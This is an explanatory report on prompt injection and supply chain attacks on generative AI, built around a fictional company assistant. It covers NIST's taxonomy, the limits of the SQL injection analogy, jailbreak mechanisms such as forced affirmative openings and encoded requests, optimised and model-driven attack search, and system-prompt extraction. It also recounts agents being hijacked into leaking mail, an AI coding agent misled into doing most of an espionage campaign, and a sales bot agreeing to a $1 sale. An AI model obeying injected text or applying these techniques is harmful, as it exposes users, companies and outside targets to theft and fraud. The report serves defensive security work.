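# Prompt injection and supply chain attacks on generative AI systems

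## How generative AI systems take instructions, and what that exposes

Generative AI systems produce new content, such as text, code or images, often in response to instructions in ordinary language. A text-based system is built around a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time. Two kinds of attack exploit how these systems work and how companies assemble them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text as if it came from someone authorised to give it instructions. In a supply chain attack, an attacker compromises the data, the model, the software or a tool before the victim uses it.

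Attacks on machine learning are older than generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces poisoning attacks on spam filters back to 2008 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A spam filter is an example of predictive AI, a model that outputs a label, score or forecast for an input. Engineers train it on labelled emails so that it learns to tell spam from other mail. An attacker can get a wrong label by rewording a message or by adding bad examples to the training data, which changes what the filter learns to treat as spam. If an email asks the reader to forward last month's invoices to a new address, the filter can only use those words as evidence for or against spam, because it has no means of forwarding anything.

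If an assistant that reads and acts on mail receives the same email, it may treat the sentence about the invoices as an instruction, because its developers trained the model to carry out requests in ordinary language. The assistant can also send mail, so it could act on the request.

### A company assistant

Brackwell, a fictional wholesaler of catering equipment, is the example throughout. Its office staff use an assistant that reads their email and the company's shared documents, searches the web and sends email. The assistant is an agent, which is software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to the model. Each function the agent can call, such as "search the web" or "send an email", is a tool.

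| What the assistant reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (Brackwell's standing instructions) | Brackwell's developers |
| Requests | The employee at the keyboard |
| Email | Anyone who knows the employee's address |
| Shared documents | Employees, and outside partners with editing rights |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page, or post a comment on one |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier, and whoever wrote the material the tool returns |

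The assistant has the permissions of the employee who uses it. It can open everything in her mailbox and every shared document she can open, fetch any public web page, and send mail in her name to any address without asking her. It cannot make payments or delete files.

Brackwell wrote little of this itself. It rents the main model from a large AI developer. A second, smaller model ranks documents for search. Brackwell downloaded it from a public repository and paid a contractor to adapt it to the company's paperwork. The loop that runs the agent comes from open-source packages. The mail tool comes from a software vendor and connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools and data.

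### One request, from start to finish

Suppose Ines, who works in purchasing, asks the assistant to check whether a supplier's latest email matches the delivery terms in the contract and to reply to the supplier.

1. The application lays down the system prompt and a list of the available tools, with a description of each. Ines's message goes underneath.
2. The application searches the shared documents, finds the delivery clause of the contract and adds it. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetching documents at the time of a query and putting them in front of the model.
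3. The application converts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as one sequence. The model's continuation is a request to use the mail tool.
4. The application runs the tool, appends the text of the supplier's email to the sequence, and calls the model again.
5. The model's next continuation is another tool request, this time to send a reply. The application sends it, appends the result and calls the model once more, and the model produces a closing message to Ines.

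A model's context is everything it reads before it answers. By step 5, the context contains text written by Brackwell's developers, Ines, the lawyers who drafted the contract and whoever sent the email.

Only a few markers in the sequence separate one writer's text from the next. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, explains how they work. The library turns a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", into a single sequence of tokens with control tokens between messages. As Hugging Face put it, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The format is a convention that each model learns in training. If a developer uses the wrong markers, the model performs drastically worse. If the developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

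Model developers rank these roles. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text come last and have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instruction in them unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to it. The application sets each message's role, so the supplier's email will normally arrive with the correct label. But the labels can be coarse. The user role is meant for what end users type, but OpenAI also allows it to serve as "a catch-all for data", so a developer can give a pasted document the same label as a user's instructions.

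Nothing in the model enforces the label. An operating system denies access to a file using code that runs the same way whatever the file contains. A language model has only a learned tendency to favour some sources over others, and that tendency has to hold up against each new text, including texts an attacker wrote to defeat it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the model "is instructed to prioritize" by level of authority, which fairly reflects the lack of strict enforcement. The company also conceded in the October 2025 version of the spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

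*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence of what goes wrong inside a model during prompt injection. Internal measurements of four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters showed that the models identified the speaker more by a text's style than by its role marker. The study did not measure larger models this way, so the mechanism may differ in them.

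### Who trains the model, and who deploys it

A model acquires its tendencies in training, well before a company like Brackwell uses it. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could check by hand. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained for conversation. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as answers to imitate and people's judgements of which of two answers is better. At deployment, people start to use the model. The developer either hosts it and sells access, or releases the weights, the numbers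 that make up the model, for others to run and modify. Application developers then add system prompts, documents and tools.

A single team can build a spam filter, but the work behind generative AI is more often divided. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations commonly handle the data collection, training, deployment and application. The two models in the Hugging Face guide are a small example. Both began as the same base model, Mistral-7B. Mistral AI published one fine-tuned version, and a team at Hugging Face published the other, Zephyr, with different control tokens. A company that downloads Zephyr therefore relies on the Hugging Face team's fine-tuning, Mistral AI's pre-training, and the writers of whatever web pages went into that pre-training.

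An attacker can interfere at each handover. AI systems inherit the ordinary weaknesses of the software supply chain, such as reliance on other people's packages. Vassilev and colleagues also list dependencies that conventional software does not have: data, third-party models and plugins. At Brackwell, somebody who tampered with the document-ranking model before the company downloaded it could influence which passages reach the main model's context without sending anyone an email.

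### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection seemed familiar to security engineers when they first encountered it. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line of text could divert GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, from a translation task. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack by analogy with SQL injection.

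Applications use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written application builds its query by inserting a visitor's input, such as a username typed into a web form, directly into a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end that command early and add another, and the database runs both. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text.

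Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the input as a value, whatever it contains. Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. An update to his post reported that one OpenAI model already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, but that attacks through the input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current model architectures.

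In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the weaknesses of language model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They, too, compare this to SQL injection, calling it "a similar flaw."

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), an NCSC technical director who signs himself David C argued that the comparison had become dangerous. A database engine processes commands and values differently, and a parameterised query works by enforcing that difference. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions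 and data. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking the data as data, does not change how the underlying technology works, so David C concluded that there may never be a complete fix.

NIST and the NCSC disagree less than they seem to, because NIST is describing the cause of the problem while the NCSC is discussing how to fix it. Vassilev and colleagues are no more hopeful about fixes. They note that the widely used machine learning algorithms come without security proofs, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. The comparison is still useful for finding the problem. An engineer used to looking for places where untrusted input reaches a trusted command will quickly find them in Brackwell's table of inputs, but the comparison will mislead her when she looks for a fix. "May never" is a judgement about the models people build now, and a different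 architecture could change it.

The difference between preventing prompt injection and only reducing it matters in practice, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. People often tell Willison that a defence which works 99% of the time is worth having, since no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) rejects that premise, because parameterised queries protect fully against SQL injection.

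### What follows for a defender

David C proposes a different model, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He tells defenders to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to treat what remains as an ongoing risk that someone in the organisation must be responsible for. He warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword without limit, and against any product whose vendor claims to "stop" prompt injection. Logging is worthwhile because attackers usually need several tries, and the failed tool calls may reveal them.

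He measures impact by assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. For Brackwell, that means any stranger who can email Ines might read her mailbox and send mail as her. David C cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's information should drop to that person's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the assistant from carrying out Ines's request. The assistant had to read an outsider's email, consult a confidential contract and send a message, all in one context, and no outsider should be able to direct all of that. Brackwell could have the assistant draft the reply and leave Ines to send it, which would take her a few seconds, or it could consider designs that use ordinary code to limit what the agent may do.

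Official advice has since moved further towards limits outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States recommend granting the minimum access for the shortest time, using temporary credentials, and keeping a clear view of third-party models, tools and integrations. In August 2026 the NCSC again urged sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. An assistant that sends mail to any address without asking is a plausible example.

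## Deciding which class an attack belongs to

Suppose the assistant sends a confidential contract to an address that nobody at Brackwell recognises. The cause could be a stranger's email, a web page, an update to the mail tool or the employee using the assistant. The log might contain the same sent message in every case, but Brackwell would have to respond differently to each cause. Blocking a sender would leave a compromised tool in place, and a dishonest employee could still misuse the assistant after the tool was replaced.

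NIST's taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for telling these cases apart. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, and knowledge. Four questions cover most of these criteria.

### Four questions

1. What does the attacker control? For generative AI there are four main possibilities: some of the training data, the model's parameters, the queries that go to the model, and the resources it reads at run time, such as documents and web pages.
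2. When does the attack happen? It may happen in training or after deployment. A backdoor involves both, since the attacker plants it before deployment and sets it off later with a trigger.
3. What does it violate? An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what its owner intended. An attack on privacy gets at restricted information. Misuse means getting round technical limits that the owner has set on the system's use.
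4. Whom does it harm? NIST does not classify by victim, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that indirect prompt injection often harms the system's own user. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker.

The table lists the main attack classes for generative AI, with their codes from NIST's index. The last column is a rule of thumb and has no code.

| Attacker controls | When | Class | Can violate | Usual victim |
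|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Availability (.01), integrity (.02) | Anyone who relies on the model |
| Training data, then the trigger | Training and deployment | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Integrity (.02), privacy (.03) | Anyone who relies on the model |
| Training data | Training | Targeted poisoning (.024), which changes behaviour on a few chosen inputs | Integrity (.02) | People who make the chosen queries |
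| Model parameters | Before the victim adopts the model | Model poisoning (.051) | Listed only under supply chain attacks (.05) | The company that adopts the model, and its users |
| Queries | Deployment | Direct prompting, including direct prompt injection and jailbreaks (.018) | Availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03), misuse (.04) | The system's owner, or outsiders |
| Resources read at run time | Deployment | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03) | The user |

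The first question is usually enough to identify the class. The third is still necessary because one technique can do several kinds of harm. An email that makes the assistant leak a contract is NISTAML.015 with NISTAML.03, while one that makes it write a false summary is NISTAML.015 with NISTAML.02. The index was new in 2025. When presenting the edition, Vassilev described the index as a way to refer to attacks precisely and to help industry build products that check compliance.

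The index gives supply chain attacks a top-level code alongside availability and privacy. Those two codes describe kinds of harm, but a supply chain is a route of attack, so anyone recording a poisoned model still has to say what it did. The index also puts only model poisoning under the supply chain code, while the chapter on supply chain attacks covers data poisoning as well. An organisation that adopts the codes should write down how it handles such cases so that its analysts classify the same incident the same way.

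An attack's class does not depend on what the attacker knows about the model. Someone who has the model's weights (a white-box attacker) and someone who can only send queries (a black-box attacker) may both be attempting a jailbreak. The white-box attacker has better means of finding one, so a tester should record which kind of attacker they assumed.

### A small change to the input, or a different task

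Prompt injection and evasion differ in their formal definitions. Engineers who know evasion, the best-studied attack on a deployed predictive model, may expect prompt injection to be the same attack carried out through text.

Let f be a trained classifier, x an input such as a photograph, and f(x) the label the classifier gives it. In the standard version of evasion, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the input, such that

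‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size in several ways, including the number of pixels that change, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the largest change to any single pixel. Under the last measure, if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with value 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's label changes.

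The bound is meant to keep the right answer fixed. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the new label would count as a successful attack under the definition.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu et al., 2023) defines prompt injection in terms of tasks. An application has a target task, which consists of an instruction s<sup>t</sup> and data x<sup>t</sup>. For Brackwell, s<sup>t</sup> might be "summarise this email" and x<sup>t</sup> the email. The attacker wants the application to do a different task, called the injected task, such as forwarding a contract. A prompt injection attack modifies x<sup>t</sup> so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

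This definition has no ε, and adding one would not help. A stranger who writes to Ines composes the entire email, so there is no harmless original for it to stay close to. Even when an original exists, as with a shared document that somebody edits, the amount of new text is a poor measure of the danger, because one added sentence may redirect the assistant while ten added pages may do nothing. The definition also doesn't need a bound to keep the right answer fixed, because the instruction to summarise determines what the assistant should do, however much of the email the attacker wrote. A correct response might report that the sender asks for a contract, but it would not involve sending one.

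The missing bound makes it harder to prove that a defence works, which is sometimes possible against evasion. In randomised smoothing, for example, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most likely label. For some inputs, this guarantees that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the answer. An equivalent guarantee for the email assistant would have to cover every email that anyone could write.

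The success of an injection attack is also harder to measure than that of an evasion attack, because the tester has to decide which task the application carried out instead of comparing two labels.

Both definitions leave out things that happen in practice. Real attackers do not always use small perturbations to evade detection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector whose image classifier marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

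The definition by Liu and colleagues is too narrow because it uses the word "instead". A competent attacker would want the assistant to produce the summary *and* forward the contract, so that Ines notices nothing. Vassilev and colleagues include this case by saying that a hijacked agent performs the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. Their wording is safer for a test, since a tester who looked only for failed summaries would miss an attack that still produced one.

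### What carries over from predictive AI

Five classes each keep the same code in both NIST's list for predictive AI and its list for generative AI: data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, model poisoning by a supplier, and membership inference. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so one simple method is to guess that a record was among them if the model's error on it is below a threshold, commonly the average error on training examples.

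Direct prompting and indirect prompt injection are new with generative AI, since a spam filter, for example, takes no instructions. Misuse is also a new goal for attackers, because the owner of a spam filter has little reason to restrict its output.

Evasion is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues named it in the 2023 edition as one of the predictive AI attacks that also apply to generative AI, but dropped it from those examples in 2025. Researchers still use many evasion methods against generative AI. They look for jailbreaks with search techniques first developed to fool text classifiers, so a team that knows evasion will recognise the mathematics even though the attacker's aim has changed.

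In a privacy attack on a predictive model, the attacker mostly infers things about the training data or the model itself by sending queries and studying the answers. A generative system can also reveal what is in its context. Brackwell's contracts were never in the main model's training data, but the assistant can read one out or email it to a stranger. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, so it does not protect a document that the application fetches at run time.

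Attacks on availability have become easier to write. To slow down a predictive model, an attacker typically uses optimisation to find inputs that require unusual amounts of computation. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may only need to ask a language model to do a time-consuming task.

Supply chain attacks appear in both of NIST's lists under the same code, and Vassilev and colleagues say that the risks they describe for generative models also apply to predictive ones. Brackwell's document-ranking model, for example, is predictive AI because it outputs a score for each document, but Brackwell relies on outsiders for it just as it does for the main model. The difference between the two kinds of AI is one of degree. Much of the research on poisoning predictive models concerns federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and a dishonest one can send in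 bad updates. With generative AI, companies more often build on somebody else's finished model, so more outsiders have had a chance to interfere.

### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past a model's own safety training, is a form of prompt injection. Willison treats it as a separate problem and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join trusted instructions to untrusted text. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

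NIST has moved from a view close to OWASP's towards the other one. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues described a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection intended to abuse the model. In 2025 they introduced "direct prompting attack" as a broader term for any attack by the system's main user. Direct prompt injection is now the kind in which the user's instructions are appended to higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt, and a jailbreak is the kind that aims to get round restrictions on output. An attack can be both, but need not be. Someone who runs a downloaded model with no system prompt and coaxes it into an answer it would normally refuse has jailbroken it without injecting anything. An employee who persuades Brackwell's assistant to ignore the house rules on which suppliers it may contact has used direct prompt injection, though the model's safety training may not cover suppliers.

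The 2025 edition is not entirely consistent. Its index still uses "Prompt Injection" as the name for code .018, which covers every direct prompting attack. The glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack, but the chapter on indirect prompt injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques available to a third party. The second usage makes sense if "jailbreaking" describes an attack's wording, since a third party can put the same tricks in an email that a user would type into a chat window. But it obscures who the attacker is, which the distinction between direct and indirect attacks is meant to identify.

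Willison's distinction is more useful for securing an application. A vendor may test a model against a thousand jailbreaks and report good resistance to "prompt injection", which is a fair description under OWASP's usage. But Brackwell would learn almost nothing from that result about whether an outside email can make the assistant forward a contract. No one will impose a single definition, so a buyer should ask who supplied the malicious text in each test, where it entered the context and what it was meant to achieve.

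### What NIST counts as a supply chain attack

The dispute over supply chains is about which attacks the class covers. The 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, began its discussion of supply chain attacks on generative AI with unsafe model files. Vassilev and colleagues warned that several common formats for saving a model let an attacker's code run when somebody loads the file. They also listed control of source code among the capabilities of an attacker on generative AI.

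Supply chain attacks did not fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy even then. Cisco explained in a blog post that NIST left them out of its diagram of generative AI attacks because they are "not a violation specific to a model".

NIST announced the 2025 edition with the news that it had updated and restructured the generative AI section. The changes that matter most for classification are these:

| Topic | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
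|---|---|---|
| Supply chain attacks on generative AI | Unsafe model files, then poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Attacker's capabilities (generative AI) | Includes control of source code | Control of the model takes its place |
| Fourth goal | Abuse: turning the system to the attacker's own purposes | Misuse: getting round the owner's technical restrictions |
| Attacks by the user | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting, with direct prompt injection and jailbreaks as kinds of it |
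| Agents | A short item among deployment practices | A section of their own |

The new fourth goal is narrower than the 2023 category of abuse. In 2023, a web page that made a chatbot steer its user to a fraudulent site counted as abuse. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues discuss the same attack under integrity, because the attacker corrupts the chatbot's answer without lifting any restriction. Anyone comparing incident records made under the two editions has to account for this change.

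Vassilev and colleagues (2025) dropped unsafe model files because they limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding software to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. They still call the other supply chain risks critical. This scope makes sense for a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, because a file that runs hidden code when opened is dangerous whether it holds a language model or a spreadsheet.

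NIST does not apply this distinction everywhere. Its chapter on predictive AI describes suppliers slipping malicious code into a model or its components, and lists control of source code as a capability. More importantly, Brackwell is exposed to attacks that fall outside the research field. If an attacker compromised one of the open-source packages that run the agent, the company could lose its mail without anyone poisoning data or a model, and NIST's generative AI index has no specific code for that. A security team that used the index as its complete checklist would miss the packages. The team needs the wider definition of a supply chain attack, which includes software and tools, and it needs to use NIST's codes alongside an ordinary software security scheme.

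### Five cases at Brackwell

| What happens | Attacker controls | Technique | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email instructs the assistant to forward a contract | A resource read at run time | Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Privacy (.03) |
| An employee talks the assistant into drafting a forged invoice that the model would normally refuse to write | Queries | Jailbreak (.018) | Misuse (.04) |
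| Someone adds examples to the contractor's training set so that any document with a certain phrase ranks first | Training data, then the phrase | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Integrity (.02) |
| An outside partner changes a delivery date in a shared document, and the assistant repeats the wrong date | A resource read at run time | Indirect prompt injection (.015), on NIST's usage | Integrity (.02) |
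| The mail tool arrives with a description that instructs the assistant to copy every message to an outside address | A component, and text read at run time | Indirect prompt injection (.015) and a supply chain attack (.05) | Privacy (.03) |

If the stranger also worded the email to get past Brackwell's spam filter, the email involves a second attack, evasion (.022), which targets the filter. It helps to classify the attack separately for each component the attacker had to get past.

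In the forged invoice case, the employee gets what he wants and the victim is whoever receives the invoice. The training set case would instead be model poisoning (.051) if the contractor altered the ranking model's weights directly, and Brackwell would look for the evidence in the model file rather than in the training examples.

The two accounts classify the altered delivery date differently. Vassilev and colleagues include tampering with a system's knowledge base among the techniques of indirect prompt injection. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, the altered date would not count as prompt injection, because the assistant performs exactly the task Ines gave it, on false data. Their definition is more useful here for choosing a fix. A model that ignored every instruction in every document would still repeat the wrong date, so Brackwell should look at who can edit its contracts.

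The tool description attack belongs to two classes, one for how the attacker got in and one for how the attack works. The attacker got in through the supply chain, by compromising the tool before Brackwell used it. This gets only the general code .05, because nobody poisoned a model. The attack then works as an indirect prompt injection, because the application places the description in the context and the model follows an instruction that neither Brackwell nor Ines wrote.

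If Brackwell recorded only one class, it would miss half of the response. The supply chain entry tells staff to investigate the vendor, the installed version and other customers who may have the same one. The injection entry tells them to find out why the assistant could copy mail to an unknown address at all. If the tool were harmless and had only returned a malicious email that someone sent to Ines, only the injection entry would apply. An update can turn a harmless tool into a malicious one overnight, so Brackwell has to treat each new version of a tool's description as a new component, even if it approved the tool months ago.

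## Direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker

In a direct attack, an employee types the malicious instructions into Brackwell's mail tool. Nobody has tampered with the tool or planted anything in a supplier's email. The application correctly passes the instructions to the model under the user role, so checking where the text came from will not expose the attack. Brackwell has to ask instead what the employee could gain from it.

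### The first public attacks

Willison's September 2022 post naming prompt injection also records some of the first attempts to stop it. After Goodside's translation example worked, he added a warning to the developer's instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but GPT-3 still obeyed the attacker's sentence. He then put the user's text in quotation marks in a fixed data format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that defeated that too.

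Willison found that the same method could make GPT-3 print the developer's prompt. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. Twitter users soon got it to recite its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to write as "we", and one user got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

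Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named and measured two of these outcomes in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print text the attacker chose instead of doing the application's task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print the application's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro wrote simple attacks by hand and ran them against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time in their main test and 70% when the chosen text was harmless. Prompt leaking succeeded 2.9% of the time with one wording and 23.6% with another, so a tester who tried only the first would have badly underestimated the risk.

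The newest version of GPT-3 in the study was the easiest to hijack, with attacks succeeding 58.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the smallest model. The rate did not rise steadily across the models in between, but it makes sense that a model which is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. All of these models predate ChatGPT, so the percentages are out of date.

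### Why restrictions give way

Developers later trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and users found ways around that too. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations.

The first is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The phrase is harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to produce it. In ordinary text, a refusal very rarely follows such a phrase, so the model goes on to comply with the request. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack, which forbade the words that refusals usually contain,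 stopped working when they reversed its rules to encourage apologies.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A large model may have learned from the web to read an unusual encoding, but its safety training probably included no requests in that encoding. The model can therefore understand a disguised request without having learned to refuse it. Rare languages, split-up words and odd output formats can have the same effect.

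Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. Their attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' safety tests. The full set of requests also included 317 that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, and the attacks succeeded on over 96% of the full set. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of accuracy.

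They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve conflicting objectives and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training has to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the second explanation by combining attack techniques, on the hypothesis that a model may resist each one separately but fail when they are used together.

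Wei and colleagues studied restrictions learned in safety training, but their explanations also apply to a developer's instructions in a system prompt. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses those explanations to sort methods of extracting system prompts. Persuasive methods, such as claiming to be an auditor, exploit the conflict between helping the user and obeying the developer. Structural methods, such as asking for a translation, present the task in a form that the model may never have learned to refuse.

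### Finding an attack that works

The earliest attackers worked by hand, trying different wordings and keeping what succeeded. Optimisation does the same job with a numerical score. The attacker picks an opening y that signals agreement and searches for added text s that makes the opening as likely as possible after the request x:

maximise log P(y | x, s) over s.

An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to find changes to s that raise the score. Otherwise, the attacker can use random search or work on a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues note that some of these texts work for many different requests and transfer to other models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a downloadable model and use it against one that is only available as a service.

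In model-generated attacks, one model writes the attempts, the target answers them and a judge scores the answers. The attacker needs only query access and can spread an attack over several turns, starting with innocent questions. Zheng and colleagues built an agent of this kind with 28 hand-designed methods. It chooses the method s with the highest value of

r̄<sub>s</sub> + c√(ln N / n<sub>s</sub>),

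where r̄<sub>s</sub> is the method's success rate so far, n<sub>s</sub> is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts and c is √2. Suppose that after 12 attempts one method has worked in 5 of 10 tries and another has failed in both of its 2 tries. The first scores 1.20 and the second 1.58, so the agent tries the second again before giving up on it. This formula makes persistence cheap, and a defence that relies on attackers getting bored will not hold up against it.

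### Three goals and their victims

Vassilev and colleagues list three goals for a direct attack: enabling misuse, invading privacy and violating integrity. The victim depends on the goal.

In misuse, the victim is often somebody outside the system. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) recounts how state-sponsored hackers convinced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The agent then carried out 80–90% of an espionage campaign against roughly 30 companies, banks and government agencies, none of which had to be using the agent to be attacked. The system's owner can also be a victim, for instance when a stranger uses a company's chatbot to get free access to the underlying model and the company pays the bill.

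A privacy attack harms whoever wanted the information kept from the user, such as the developer who wrote the system prompt or a customer whose records the application has put in the context. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a user can sometimes obtain whole database rows or passages of a document just by asking, even when the application was meant only to summarise them.

Attacks on integrity usually hurt the company that runs the system. An attacker may manipulate an agent's tool calls and, in the worst case, run their own commands on the company's database. A chatbot without tools can still embarrass its owner. Serpa and colleagues cite a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot that accepted an offer of $1 for a 2024 Tahoe after a customer told it to agree with everything. The vendor withdrew the bot.

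### The privilege test

Whether a direct attack matters to Brackwell depends mostly on permissions. During a conversation, the assistant may be able to read or do things that the employee couldn't read or do from his own account without it. That extra access is the most he can gain by attacking the assistant.

Brackwell has set up the assistant to work with the permissions of whoever is using it, so A \ U contains almost nothing. An employee who gets the assistant to email a supplier excluded by company rules has broken those rules, but he could have sent the same email from his own mailbox. Brackwell should respond as if he had. Reporting the incident as a serious vulnerability would waste the company's time.

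The answer changes if Brackwell gives the assistant its own account, which can open every personnel file, and instructs it to show salaries only to the HR department. A \ U then contains everybody's salary, and only the model's learned tendency to obey the developer protects that information. Putting the assistant on the public website would be worse, because visitors have no account and couldn't already do most of what the assistant can do.

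*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), written for the security vendor Akamai, describes a fictional attack on a travel agent's AI assistant that may issue a ticket only after a successful payment. The attacker questions the assistant to learn this rule and the format of a payment record, then puts an invented record into the conversation. The assistant finds the record and books the flight. The attack works because the booking system trusts the assistant, which can issue tickets that the customer cannot issue himself. Amit recommends that every tool check its own inputs, in this case by looking up the payment in the database. The scenario does not show how often such an attack would work on a real system, but the remedy is sound regardless, because nothing said in the conversation changes the result of the database lookup.

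Important rules should be enforced in code that the conversation cannot change. For Brackwell, that means having the document store check the employee's own permissions each time the assistant requests a file.

The test considers only access, and an attacker can gain from the assistant in other ways. The employee who wanted a forged invoice was already allowed to use a word processor, but the model may write a more convincing forgery than he can. An attacker who has stolen Ines's password could read all her mail without the assistant, but would find what he wanted much faster with it. And an employee who deliberately misuses the assistant can blame it afterwards, unless Brackwell has kept a log of what he typed.

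### Can a system prompt keep a secret?

In almost every assistant, the model reads a system prompt that the user is not supposed to see. Developers sometimes store passwords and access keys there. Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's warning that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and they tested this on a large scale.

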